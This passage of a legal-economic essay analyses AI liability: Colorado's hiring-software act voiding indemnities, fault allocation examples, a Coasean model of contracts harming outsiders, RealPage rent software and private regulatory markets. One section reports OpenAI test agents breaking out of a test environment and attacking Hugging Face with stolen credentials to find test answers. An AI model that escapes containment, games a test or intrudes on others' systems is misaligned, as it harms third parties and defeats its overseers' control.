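Section 6-1-1702 requires the provider to describe the software's intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations, the categories of training data as far as it knows them, and how a person should monitor and review the results. The provider must also keep records of versions and updates for three years. A provider that neglects these duties can lose its indemnity for misuse, which gives it more reason to comply than a fine alone would.

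The act also requires an employer to tell an applicant in advance that it uses such software and, within 30 days of rejecting her, to explain in plain language what part the software played. She can ask for the names of the system and its developer, so she learns whom she might sue. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Only the attorney general can enforce these disclosure duties, and he must usually give a firm 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks it can be corrected. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. By 1 January 2027, he must adopt rules on the notices and on human review. He may also clarify what "materially influence" means, which would affect how many claims fall under section 1707.

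### A $1 million award

Suppose the shop chain rejects an applicant in February 2027, and she wins $1 million under Colorado's discrimination law. The court assigns 60% of the fault to the provider, whose model had learned to mark down older applicants, and 40% to the chain, whose recruiters never reviewed anyone the software ranked low. Both firms can pay.

| | Chain indemnifies provider in full, clause valid | Provider indemnifies chain in full, clause valid | Either clause under the new act |
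|---|---|---|---|
| Provider bears | $0 | $1 million | $600,000 |
| Chain bears | $1 million | $0 | $400,000 |
| Applicant receives | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The chain saves $600,000 if its old contract required it to indemnify the provider. It may also save the provider's legal costs, which such clauses usually cover. If the defence costs $250,000, the provider now has to pay that itself. But a chain that had negotiated a full indemnity from the provider loses $400,000 of protection. The applicant gets the same amount in each case.

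The outcome also depends on when the chain rejected her. If it had done so in December 2026, the act would not apply, and the indemnity in the same contract could still be valid.

If the provider had sold the software only for scheduling interviews, and the chain had used its data on applicants' availability to reject people, the provider would not be liable under section 1707. If the applicant sued the provider anyway and the provider spent $250,000 getting the claim dismissed, it could still use its indemnity to recover that money from the chain, as long as its documentation was in order.

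### Questions the text leaves open

Subsection (7)(a) refers to "the developer's or deployer's own acts or omissions", which most naturally means that neither firm can make the other pay for its own fault. On that reading, if the applicant collected the whole $1 million from the provider, a clause requiring the chain to reimburse the provider for the chain's own $400,000 share would be valid. To avoid paying, the chain might argue that the words cover either firm's acts, which would void this clause too, but that reading makes the word "own" almost redundant.

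It is less clear whether the law voids liability caps. Suppose the applicant collects everything from the chain, and existing law lets the chain recover $600,000 from the provider, but their contract caps the provider's liability at $100,000. The chain would bear $900,000, although it was only 40% at fault. The provider would say that a cap is not an indemnity and that (7)(c) preserves other commercial terms. The chain would answer that the cap has the *effect* of holding the provider harmless for $500,000. The chain's answer seems better, since otherwise providers could replace every void indemnity with a low cap.

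The act also applies only to claims under Colorado discrimination law. Mobley's main claims are federal, so the act would not void an indemnity for them. If an applicant wins under both federal and state law for the same rejection, the two firms may argue over which statute the money was awarded under.

### Why a legislature would void the clause

Many American states already void similar clauses in construction contracts, where a main contractor could otherwise make a small subcontractor pay for the main contractor's negligence. The usual justification is that a firm should keep a financial reason to prevent harm it can control.

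Suppose the provider's software leads to ten $1 million awards a year across all its customers, and retraining the model for $2 million would prevent half of them. If customers indemnify the provider in full, retraining costs it $2 million and saves it nothing in awards. If the provider bears 60% of each award, retraining saves it $3 million in awards. A customer can't retrain the model, and even if it could, it wouldn't spend $2 million mainly to protect the provider's other customers. If the provider indemnified the chain instead, the chain's recruiters would likewise have less reason to look beyond the ranking.

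This incentive depends on applicants suing and winning. Most people whom software wrongly rejects will never know the rejection was wrong, so the provider's expected liability will be well below the harm, though the notices should help a little.

The act can prevent sensible bargains. A court might give the chain 40% of the fault for trusting the ranking, even though the provider could have prevented the whole loss at far lower cost. The two firms might reasonably want the provider, as the least-cost avoider, to bear the whole loss, but the act forbids this even when they have equal bargaining power and good lawyers. They can still agree on conduct, such as a bias test before every update or a right to stop using the software if it fails, and this may do more for applicants than an indemnity would. Standard terms tend to place risk on the party with less bargaining power, so the act will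 probably prevent more bad bargains than good ones.

Higher prices are another objection, but they would replace a cost that customers already bear. If awards total $6 million a year, customers with the old indemnity were paying that in a few very large bills. A provider that has to pay the awards itself and has 3,000 customers needs about $2,000 more a year from each. A small employer can bear that more easily than a small chance of owing an extra $600,000. Legal costs are a stronger objection, because each firm now needs its own defence and gains by blaming the other. This might help the applicant, since the chain would also want to see the provider's bias tests.

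Insurance could also have much of the effect the act forbids. The provider can insure its $600,000 share and add the premium to its price. A contract might also require the chain to buy a policy that covers the provider, so that the chain pays for the provider's fault through premiums. It isn't clear whether a court would enforce that term, because (7)(a) voids anything with the effect of an indemnity, while (7)(d) protects the right to obtain insurance and claim on it. Insurance is still better than an indemnity in one respect, because an insurer may insist on a bias test, whereas an indemnity in standard terms stays the same however badly the software performs.

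### How jurors divide fault when AI is involved

Under section 1707, each percentage point of fault in the example is worth $10,000. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people choose such percentages. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

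The mock jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company behind the AI system, the person using it, and the system itself. They then learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Nguyen and colleagues call the company the deployer, but in the hiring example it is closer to the provider, and the user is closer to the employer.

In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. When they had to move that blame elsewhere, they didn't always give it all to the company. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the system (73%), some went to the victim, the user or both. Part of this may be because people scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. Even after allowing for that, blame shifted towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

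Suppose a juror in the shop chain's case initially assigns 50% of the fault to the provider, 30% to the chain and 20% to the software. If the software's share goes to the provider, the provider owes $700,000 of the $1 million. If the juror instead scales up both firms' shares proportionally, the provider owes $625,000. The provider therefore has a reason to say the software acted on its own, and the chain has a reason to call it the provider's product.

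The study had no hiring case, and its participants decided alone online, without hearing lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors. It also didn't test the split between a model's developer and a separate company that deploys it. Nguyen and colleagues reason that two corporations can settle that by contract, a freedom Colorado has now restricted. In a hiring case, the victim is also less likely to be blamed, since applying for a job is hardly careless, and section 1707 doesn't allow a court to assign the claimant a share of the blame unless existing law already does.

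In a third round, some participants learned about rules under which a small change in fault greatly changes who pays. One was joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect full damages from any defendant that is partly at fault. Participants changed their answers enough to trigger or avoid such a rule in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not learned about these rules. One participant raised the company's share of fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the threshold for one of the rules, and explained the change with an assumption that was not in the case.

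Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for companies and users that handle generative AI carelessly. Colorado's act leaves this question to existing law, and the answer could matter greatly to the applicant if the provider has only $100,000. If each firm owes only its own share, she collects $400,000 from the chain and at most $100,000 from the provider. Under the old indemnity, the chain would also have owed the provider's $600,000, and she would probably have received at least part of that. Voiding the clause therefore reduces what she collects, although her award is the same. With joint and several liability, she could collect the full $1 million from the chain, which would then have to pursue the provider for its $600,000 share, most of which the provider couldn't pay.

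## Why a contract that suits both sides can leave others worse off

Colorado's rule on indemnities is based on the assumption that two firms may agree on terms that suit them both but harm someone else. A small model shows when firms will agree to such terms.

Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that the AI system writing storage instructions for the shop chain's warehouses causes a fire that does $10 million of damage to neighbouring buildings. The vendor could cut the risk to 1% by checking every instruction against a list of chemicals that react with each other, which would cost $200,000 a year.

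Society gains from the check if its cost, *c*, is less than *dH*, where *H* is the harm and *d* is how much the check reduces its probability. Here *dH* is 0.04 × $10 million, or $400,000 a year, which is twice the cost.

The vendor and the chain count only the share *s* of the harm that they expect to pay for, so they gain from the check only if c < sdH. If s is 0.2, the check saves them $80,000 a year but costs $200,000, so they skip it.

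Dividing the loss differently between the vendor and the chain doesn't help. If the vendor indemnifies the chain in full, checking saves the vendor $80,000. If they share the loss equally, checking saves each of them $40,000. The total saving is the same, so the check pays for itself only if s is above c ÷ dH, which is 0.5 here. The indemnity also doesn't stop the neighbours from suing either firm.

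Firms also care about things other than damages. If a fire would cost these two more than $3 million in lost sales, the check would be worth it to them even with s at 0.2. But customers often don't hear about harm to outsiders, or don't mind it much.

### Bargaining when the firms pay for everything

If s is 1, the firms expect to pay for all the damage, and the check saves them $400,000 a year. Suppose the chain could hire a chemist for $350,000 who would reduce the risk by the same amount.

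The vendor is the least-cost avoider, and it will run the check whichever side bears the loss under the contract. If the vendor bears the loss, it will spend $200,000 on the check. If the chain bears the loss, it could hire the chemist, but it would do better to pay the vendor $250,000 to run the check. The vendor then makes $50,000, and the chain spends $100,000 less than it would on the chemist.

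This applies the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that people who can bargain without cost will reach the efficient result wherever the law places the loss. It is the best general argument for letting firms write their own terms. The firms know whether a chemist or a software check is cheaper, so a legislator doesn't need to.

In principle, the argument also applies to the neighbours. When s is 0.2, they bear the other 80% of the harm, so the check is worth $320,000 a year to them. It would leave the firms $120,000 a year worse off. If the neighbours paid the firms between $120,000 and $320,000 a year to run the check, everyone would be better off.

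This bargain will almost certainly never happen. The neighbours don't know what software the warehouse uses. If there are 40 of them, each would prefer to let the other 39 pay. And a firm that can charge its neighbours for reducing the risk of fire has a reason to look dangerous. Coase stressed that bargaining usually has costs, and for outsiders these are often high enough to rule it out.

### Why firms expect to pay only part of the harm

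Let *p* be the chance that the victims sue and win, and *a* the share of their damages that the firms can pay. Then *s* = *p* × *a*. In the warehouse example, *p* might be 0.4 and *a* 0.5, which gives *s* = 0.2.

One reason for a low p is that harm from AI can be hard to prove. The fire may destroy the logs, and the chain may argue that a worker ignored the instructions. A rejected job applicant has an even harder time proving harm, since she may not know that software ranked her.

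Harm can also be spread across so many people that none of them has enough reason to sue alone. If the same $10 million loss fell on 100,000 people, each would lose only $100. Class actions let victims sue together, but they first have to show that they have enough in common, which Workday now disputes.

A confidential settlement is itself a contract that can suit both sides and leave others worse off, because it lowers p for everyone except the person who settles. If a vendor's software has injured ten people in separate accidents, and each has a $1 million claim but doesn't know about the others, the vendor could offer the first of them $1.5 million to keep quiet. She gets an extra $500,000, and the vendor saves money if her silence prevents even one other claim.

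The value of *a* depends on what the firms own. Suppose the vendor has $3 million, the chain can raise $2 million, and neither has insurance that covers the fire. Together they will lose $5 million whether the damage is $10 million or $50 million. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof", and the economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in 1986. A judgment-proof firm takes too little care. It also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium would pay for losses that now fall on the victims.

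The warehouse figures show how large this second effect can be. Without the check, the firms' expected payment is 5% × 0.4 × $5 million, or $100,000 a year. A policy covering the full $10 million would cost at least 5% × 0.4 × $10 million, or $200,000. The extra $100,000 mainly protects the neighbours, so the firms may well choose not to spend it.

Firms can arrange to own little, which limits how much victims can recover by suing them. A commenter on Hyperdimensional, a newsletter about AI policy, pointed out that oil tanker companies often put each ship in its own corporation for this reason. An AI vendor could do the same with each product. Even the richest developers could not pay for all the damage from a large enough catastrophe, so Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, treats them as partly judgment-proof too.

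Trout adds a cause that does not depend on s. The most successful developers are probably the ones that most underestimate the risks, because cautious developers spend more and move more slowly. If the vendor wrongly believes that its check would cut the risk of fire by only one percentage point, then even when s is 1 it will value the check at $100,000 and skip it.

### Rent-setting software

The warehouse firms have too little reason to prevent the fire, but they don't gain from it. The RealPage contracts, by contrast, were allegedly profitable because they harmed outsiders.

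RealPage licenses software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage signed a separate agreement with each landlord. The software recommended each landlord's rents using confidential data from competing landlords, such as signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Features called "guardrails" overrode the software's model in ways that tended to push rents up.

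A landlord that raises its rents alone loses tenants to the building across the street. It loses fewer if that building uses the same rent-setting software and raises its rents too, so each new software licence could make the existing ones more valuable. Each licence on its own is a contract between a software company and a customer, and better drafting would not have protected the renters. A renter's contract with the landlord sets the rent but gives her no say in how the landlord calculates it.

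Economists disagree about the size of the effect:

- The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) put the cost at $70 a month for each affected flat, or $3.8 billion in 2023. This estimate assumes that the landlords were coordinating.
- Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tested that assumption with data from 2005 to 2019. Coordination among users of the same software fitted the data better than competition did. They estimated an extra $25 a month across 4.2 million flats, or about $1.3 billion a year.
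- Slides that Calder-Wang and Kim dated six days later give $53 a month, or about $2.7 billion a year, and warn that the result is "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

The software also had a benefit, because landlords who used it responded faster to the market, which meant lower rents in downturns as well as higher rents in recoveries. Some of the increase may not come from collusion. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that sharing information can change prices even if every landlord still competes. PYMNTS describes an analysis by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol in which fixed capacity makes the gain from coordination small, presumably because a nearly full building can't take many of its rival's tenants even when the two compete.

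The estimates vary too widely to show how much renters lost. But even by the lowest estimate, landlords as a group gained a great deal from contracts that renters had no part in.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. A federal court approved the deal the following May, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). Its main terms, as the Justice Department and its impact statement describe them, are:

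- The software may not use competing landlords' non-public data when it calculates a rent, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- The models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommended rent, and any limits on increases and decreases must be symmetrical.
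- RealPage must stop surveying landlords for confidential data, and must not discuss pricing strategies with them in meetings.
- A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

One exception lets a landlord use another owner's data for a building with less than two years of its own data, if the other owner's building is in a different metropolitan area and the landlord owns no comparable building. This seems reasonable, since the two buildings hardly compete for tenants.

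These terms change how the software works but don't compensate anyone. In separate class actions, renters sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. The court approved settlements in October 2026, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlement fund is $359,925,000, and the settling companies deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

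If rents on 4.2 million flats were $25 a month too high throughout the class period of just over seven years, renters overpaid by about $9 billion. The fund is about 4% of that. The comparison is rough because the study's data end in 2019 and its flats may not match the class. But if it is approximately right, a landlord with 1,000 flats gained $300,000 a year from the contract and could expect to repay about $12,000 of it. American antitrust law allows triple damages for successful plaintiffs, which would fully restore the deterrent if a third of such claims succeeded at trial, but settlements usually cost defendants much less.

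### The break-in at Hugging Face

The RealPage contracts harmed people who weren't party to them. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, apparently no contract dealt with the risk.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and, according to KQED, reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers. In a letter from 15 states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) described an intrusion that lasted several days. Hugging Face detected it and shut it down on its own.

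Several kinds of contract might have covered this. OpenAI's business terms govern what its customers do with its models, but no customer was involved. OpenAI has published models on Hugging Face, so it has presumably accepted the platform's ordinary terms of use. Such terms usually forbid unauthorised access, and a breach of them might be easier to prove than a claim under hacking law, which generally requires intent. But Hugging Face would have to show that terms for account holders apply to agents that got in with stolen credentials. No public report mentions a promise by OpenAI, for Hugging Face's benefit, to contain its test agents or to pay if they escaped.

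The one relevant agreement on record is a binding one that California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed with OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025. It required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). This is a rare contract in which one side represented the public. The reported terms govern OpenAI's conduct but would not compensate Hugging Face.

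The two companies could hardly have negotiated in advance. Hugging Face had no reason to think that somebody else's test put it at risk, and OpenAI could not have known which companies on the internet its agents might attack. OpenAI would have had to pay for better isolation, while much of the benefit would have gone to companies it couldn't identify.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two main claims. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which endangered the public and made the company a public nuisance under state law. It also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

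Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It says it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

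OpenAI's reply is a weak defence of its own test, because a hazard that every lab knows about is easier to foresee. It is a better argument for rules that apply to every lab. A state also has powers that a contract doesn't provide. Bonta can sue on behalf of people who were put at risk but can't prove a loss, and an order to give up profits doesn't depend on measuring the harm. But Hugging Face might not receive any of that money, and no court has ruled yet on whether Bonta's claims are sound.

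### The case for putting contracts first

The policy writer Dean Ball would nevertheless give contracts a much larger role. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that contracts are the best way for firms that deal with each other to divide foreseeable losses.

Ball observes that software companies have long avoided most tort claims because their contracts disclaim liability and tort law mainly deals with physical harm. He doubts this protection will last for AI. Judges built much of modern product liability without legislation, and they could extend it to AI the same way. He compares the results of tort cases to those of a casino, where a few people win a lot and most get little.

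Ball proposes that AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent. The terms would depend on the risk, so a florist might get a generous indemnity from its AI provider and a hospital a much smaller one. The contract could include payments to outsiders. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance policies, and require developers to publish basic information about their models. In exchange, AI companies that took part would get protection from tort claims. He excludes catastrophes from the scheme and acknowledges that it would need a statute.

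The most important criticism came from a reader named Cullen, who replied on Hyperdimensional that the main dispute about AI liability concerns a careless developer and an injured stranger who have no contract. One of them has to bear the loss, and if the law gives the stranger no claim, it falls on the person who did nothing wrong and could not have invested in safety. The terms she might accept in a negotiation would also depend on what she could claim without one. Another reader raised the case of a user who harms somebody with an AI system but cannot pay damages, and argued that the developer should not escape all responsibility.

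Ball answered that AI safety advocates concentrate on harm to outsiders and neglect the risks that ordinary businesses face now. He suspected that harms that contracts can't handle are relatively rare, and said contract and tort could coexist. He also cited research casting doubt on whether tort liability makes companies more careful. Cullen accepted that liability works less well in practice than in theory but still thought it one of the better tools available.

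Ball is right about the firms that sign the contract, since the vendor and the chain can price their own losses better than a jury can. His answer is less convincing for outsiders such as job applicants and neighbours of warehouses, who are ordinary people affected by routine business uses of AI.

In the model, the tort shield Ball proposes would make s the share of the neighbours' losses that the contract promises to pay. The vendor and the chain have no reason to promise anything, so if they write the terms alone, s could fall from 0.2 to zero. But if the law required every such contract to pay outsiders at least 60% of their losses automatically, and the firms could afford it, s would rise to 0.6 and the vendor would run the check. Ball's scheme could therefore protect the neighbours better than a lawsuit does, provided the legislature sets the right minimum.

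Contract terms can strengthen or weaken deterrence even without a shield, because most firms don't bargain as Coase imagined. A model provider doesn't negotiate with small customers, and no single customer would pay for a safeguard that protects thousands of others. Deterrence is therefore stronger when the terms leave the loss with the provider, as the copyright indemnities do, than when they pass it to customers who can't correct the model.

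### Regulators that firms hire

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose a different use of contracts, in which governments would require AI companies to hire a private regulator.

They are trying to solve two problems. Legislatures can't turn broad goals into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI. Industry bodies can write technical standards, but they are not accountable to voters for choices such as how much discrimination in hiring is acceptable. In their scheme, the government sets the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars or a principle like non-discrimination. It then licenses private firms that can show they achieve it.

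Each AI company must sign a contract with one of these regulators, which can inspect the company, set requirements and collect fines. The company may choose its regulator and switch to another. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but each would have to achieve the outcome set by the government to keep its licence. One regulator could hold licences from several countries, so a company might satisfy all of those countries through a single contract.

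Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example concerns the risk of someone using a leading AI model to make biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every developer of such models must hire a licensed testing firm. An expert group would judge whether each firm's methods justified high confidence that a model was safe in this respect, and would revise its criteria as testing improved.

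In the warehouse example, the government could require the regulator to keep the yearly risk of fire below 2%. The vendor would then have to run its check, or find something cheaper that worked as well, whatever share of the damage it expected to pay. The scheme's main advantage over liability is that it doesn't depend on the neighbours suing or on the vendor being rich enough to pay for the damage.

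But the vendor and its regulator are also two parties to a contract, and a lenient regulator might suit both. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and American aviation oversight before the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. As a safeguard, the government measures the results and can revoke a regulator's licence. Watching perhaps five or ten regulators ought to be easier than watching 1,000 companies. They concede that the scheme can't make up for a government that doesn't want to regulate.

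They also expect difficulty where only two or three companies develop a type of AI, because several competing regulators can't survive on so few customers. This is a serious problem for the most powerful models. If one developer supplies half of a regulator's income, the regulator will be reluctant to fail that developer.

### Which remedy addresses which cause

Lawmakers can also leave the contracts alone and try to raise s directly. The table uses the warehouse example again, where the check costs $200,000 a year.

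| Change in the law | p | a | s | Check saves the firms | Do they run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | $80,000 | No |
| Insurance for the whole harm | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | $160,000 | No |
| Better evidence for victims | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $160,000 | No |
| Both | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | $320,000 | Yes |

Either change alone leaves the vendor unwilling to run the check. A legislature that tried only one might wrongly conclude that the change didn't work.

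**Compulsory insurance** raises a. It also helps when developers underestimate the risk, because they have to pay the insurer's price whatever they believe. The firms get the saving in the table only if the insurer can verify the check and lowers the premium for it.

Trout would combine compulsory insurance with new liability rules for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be liable even if it had not been careless, which raises *p*. It would also be the only firm liable, so victims would not have to work out which firm was at fault. In return, the law would cap what the developer owes. A cap lowers *a* for the very largest losses, but victims still gain if it is well above what the developer could have paid without insurance. Trout thinks a cap much above about $200 billion would not make developers any more careful.

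Making the developer solely liable seems sensible for a catastrophe that only the developer could have prevented. It seems less sensible for a warehouse fire, because the chain's staff can see which drums are next to each other. Trout limits his proposal to catastrophes, where sole liability fits best.

**Third-party beneficiary rights** let an outsider enforce a promise in somebody else's contract. If the vendor had promised the chain to run the check, and the neighbours could enforce that promise, they would only have to prove that the vendor skipped it, which would raise p. But the vendor and the chain have no reason to include such a promise, and even if they did, English law, for example, would let them exclude the neighbours' right to enforce it. The remedy works mainly when a statute requires the promise or a public body insists on it. A city that buys software to assess benefit claims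 could give claimants the right to enforce the supplier's testing duties.

**Non-waivable liability** adds little protection for outsiders, because two firms already can't waive their neighbours' claims. It matters more for users, who often sign away their own. Newman and Sawicki found that AI companies' terms limit access to courts, remove established claims and set procedures that favour the company. They propose voiding certain one-sided terms and, in some circumstances, penalising companies that use them. The penalty matters because a void term can still discourage people from making a claim if they don't know it is void. Between firms, a rule like Colorado's changes neither p nor a, but it can stop a provider from shifting the loss to customers who can't negotiate its terms.

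**Disclosure of contract terms** raises p because victims can learn whom to sue and what each firm had promised to do. Rejected applicants could have used this kind of information against Workday. A duty to report AI accidents to a regulator would limit the damage from confidential settlements, since the second victim could learn about the first. Firms will object that their terms are trade secrets. This objection has merit for prices, because competing suppliers that can read each other's prices can raise them together, as the landlords allegedly did. Publishing only the safety duties, test results and insurance would be enough.

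These remedies would have done little for the renters. More insurance would not have stopped the landlords from profiting, and a cheaper way to prove harm would still have left each renter with a claim for a few hundred dollars a year. Antitrust law served them better because it can forbid the arrangement itself. Hugging Face, by contrast, could identify the damage and had the means to sue, but it had no contract to read or enforce. Strict liability would have helped it most, because the company would not have had to prove that OpenAI ran the test carelessly.
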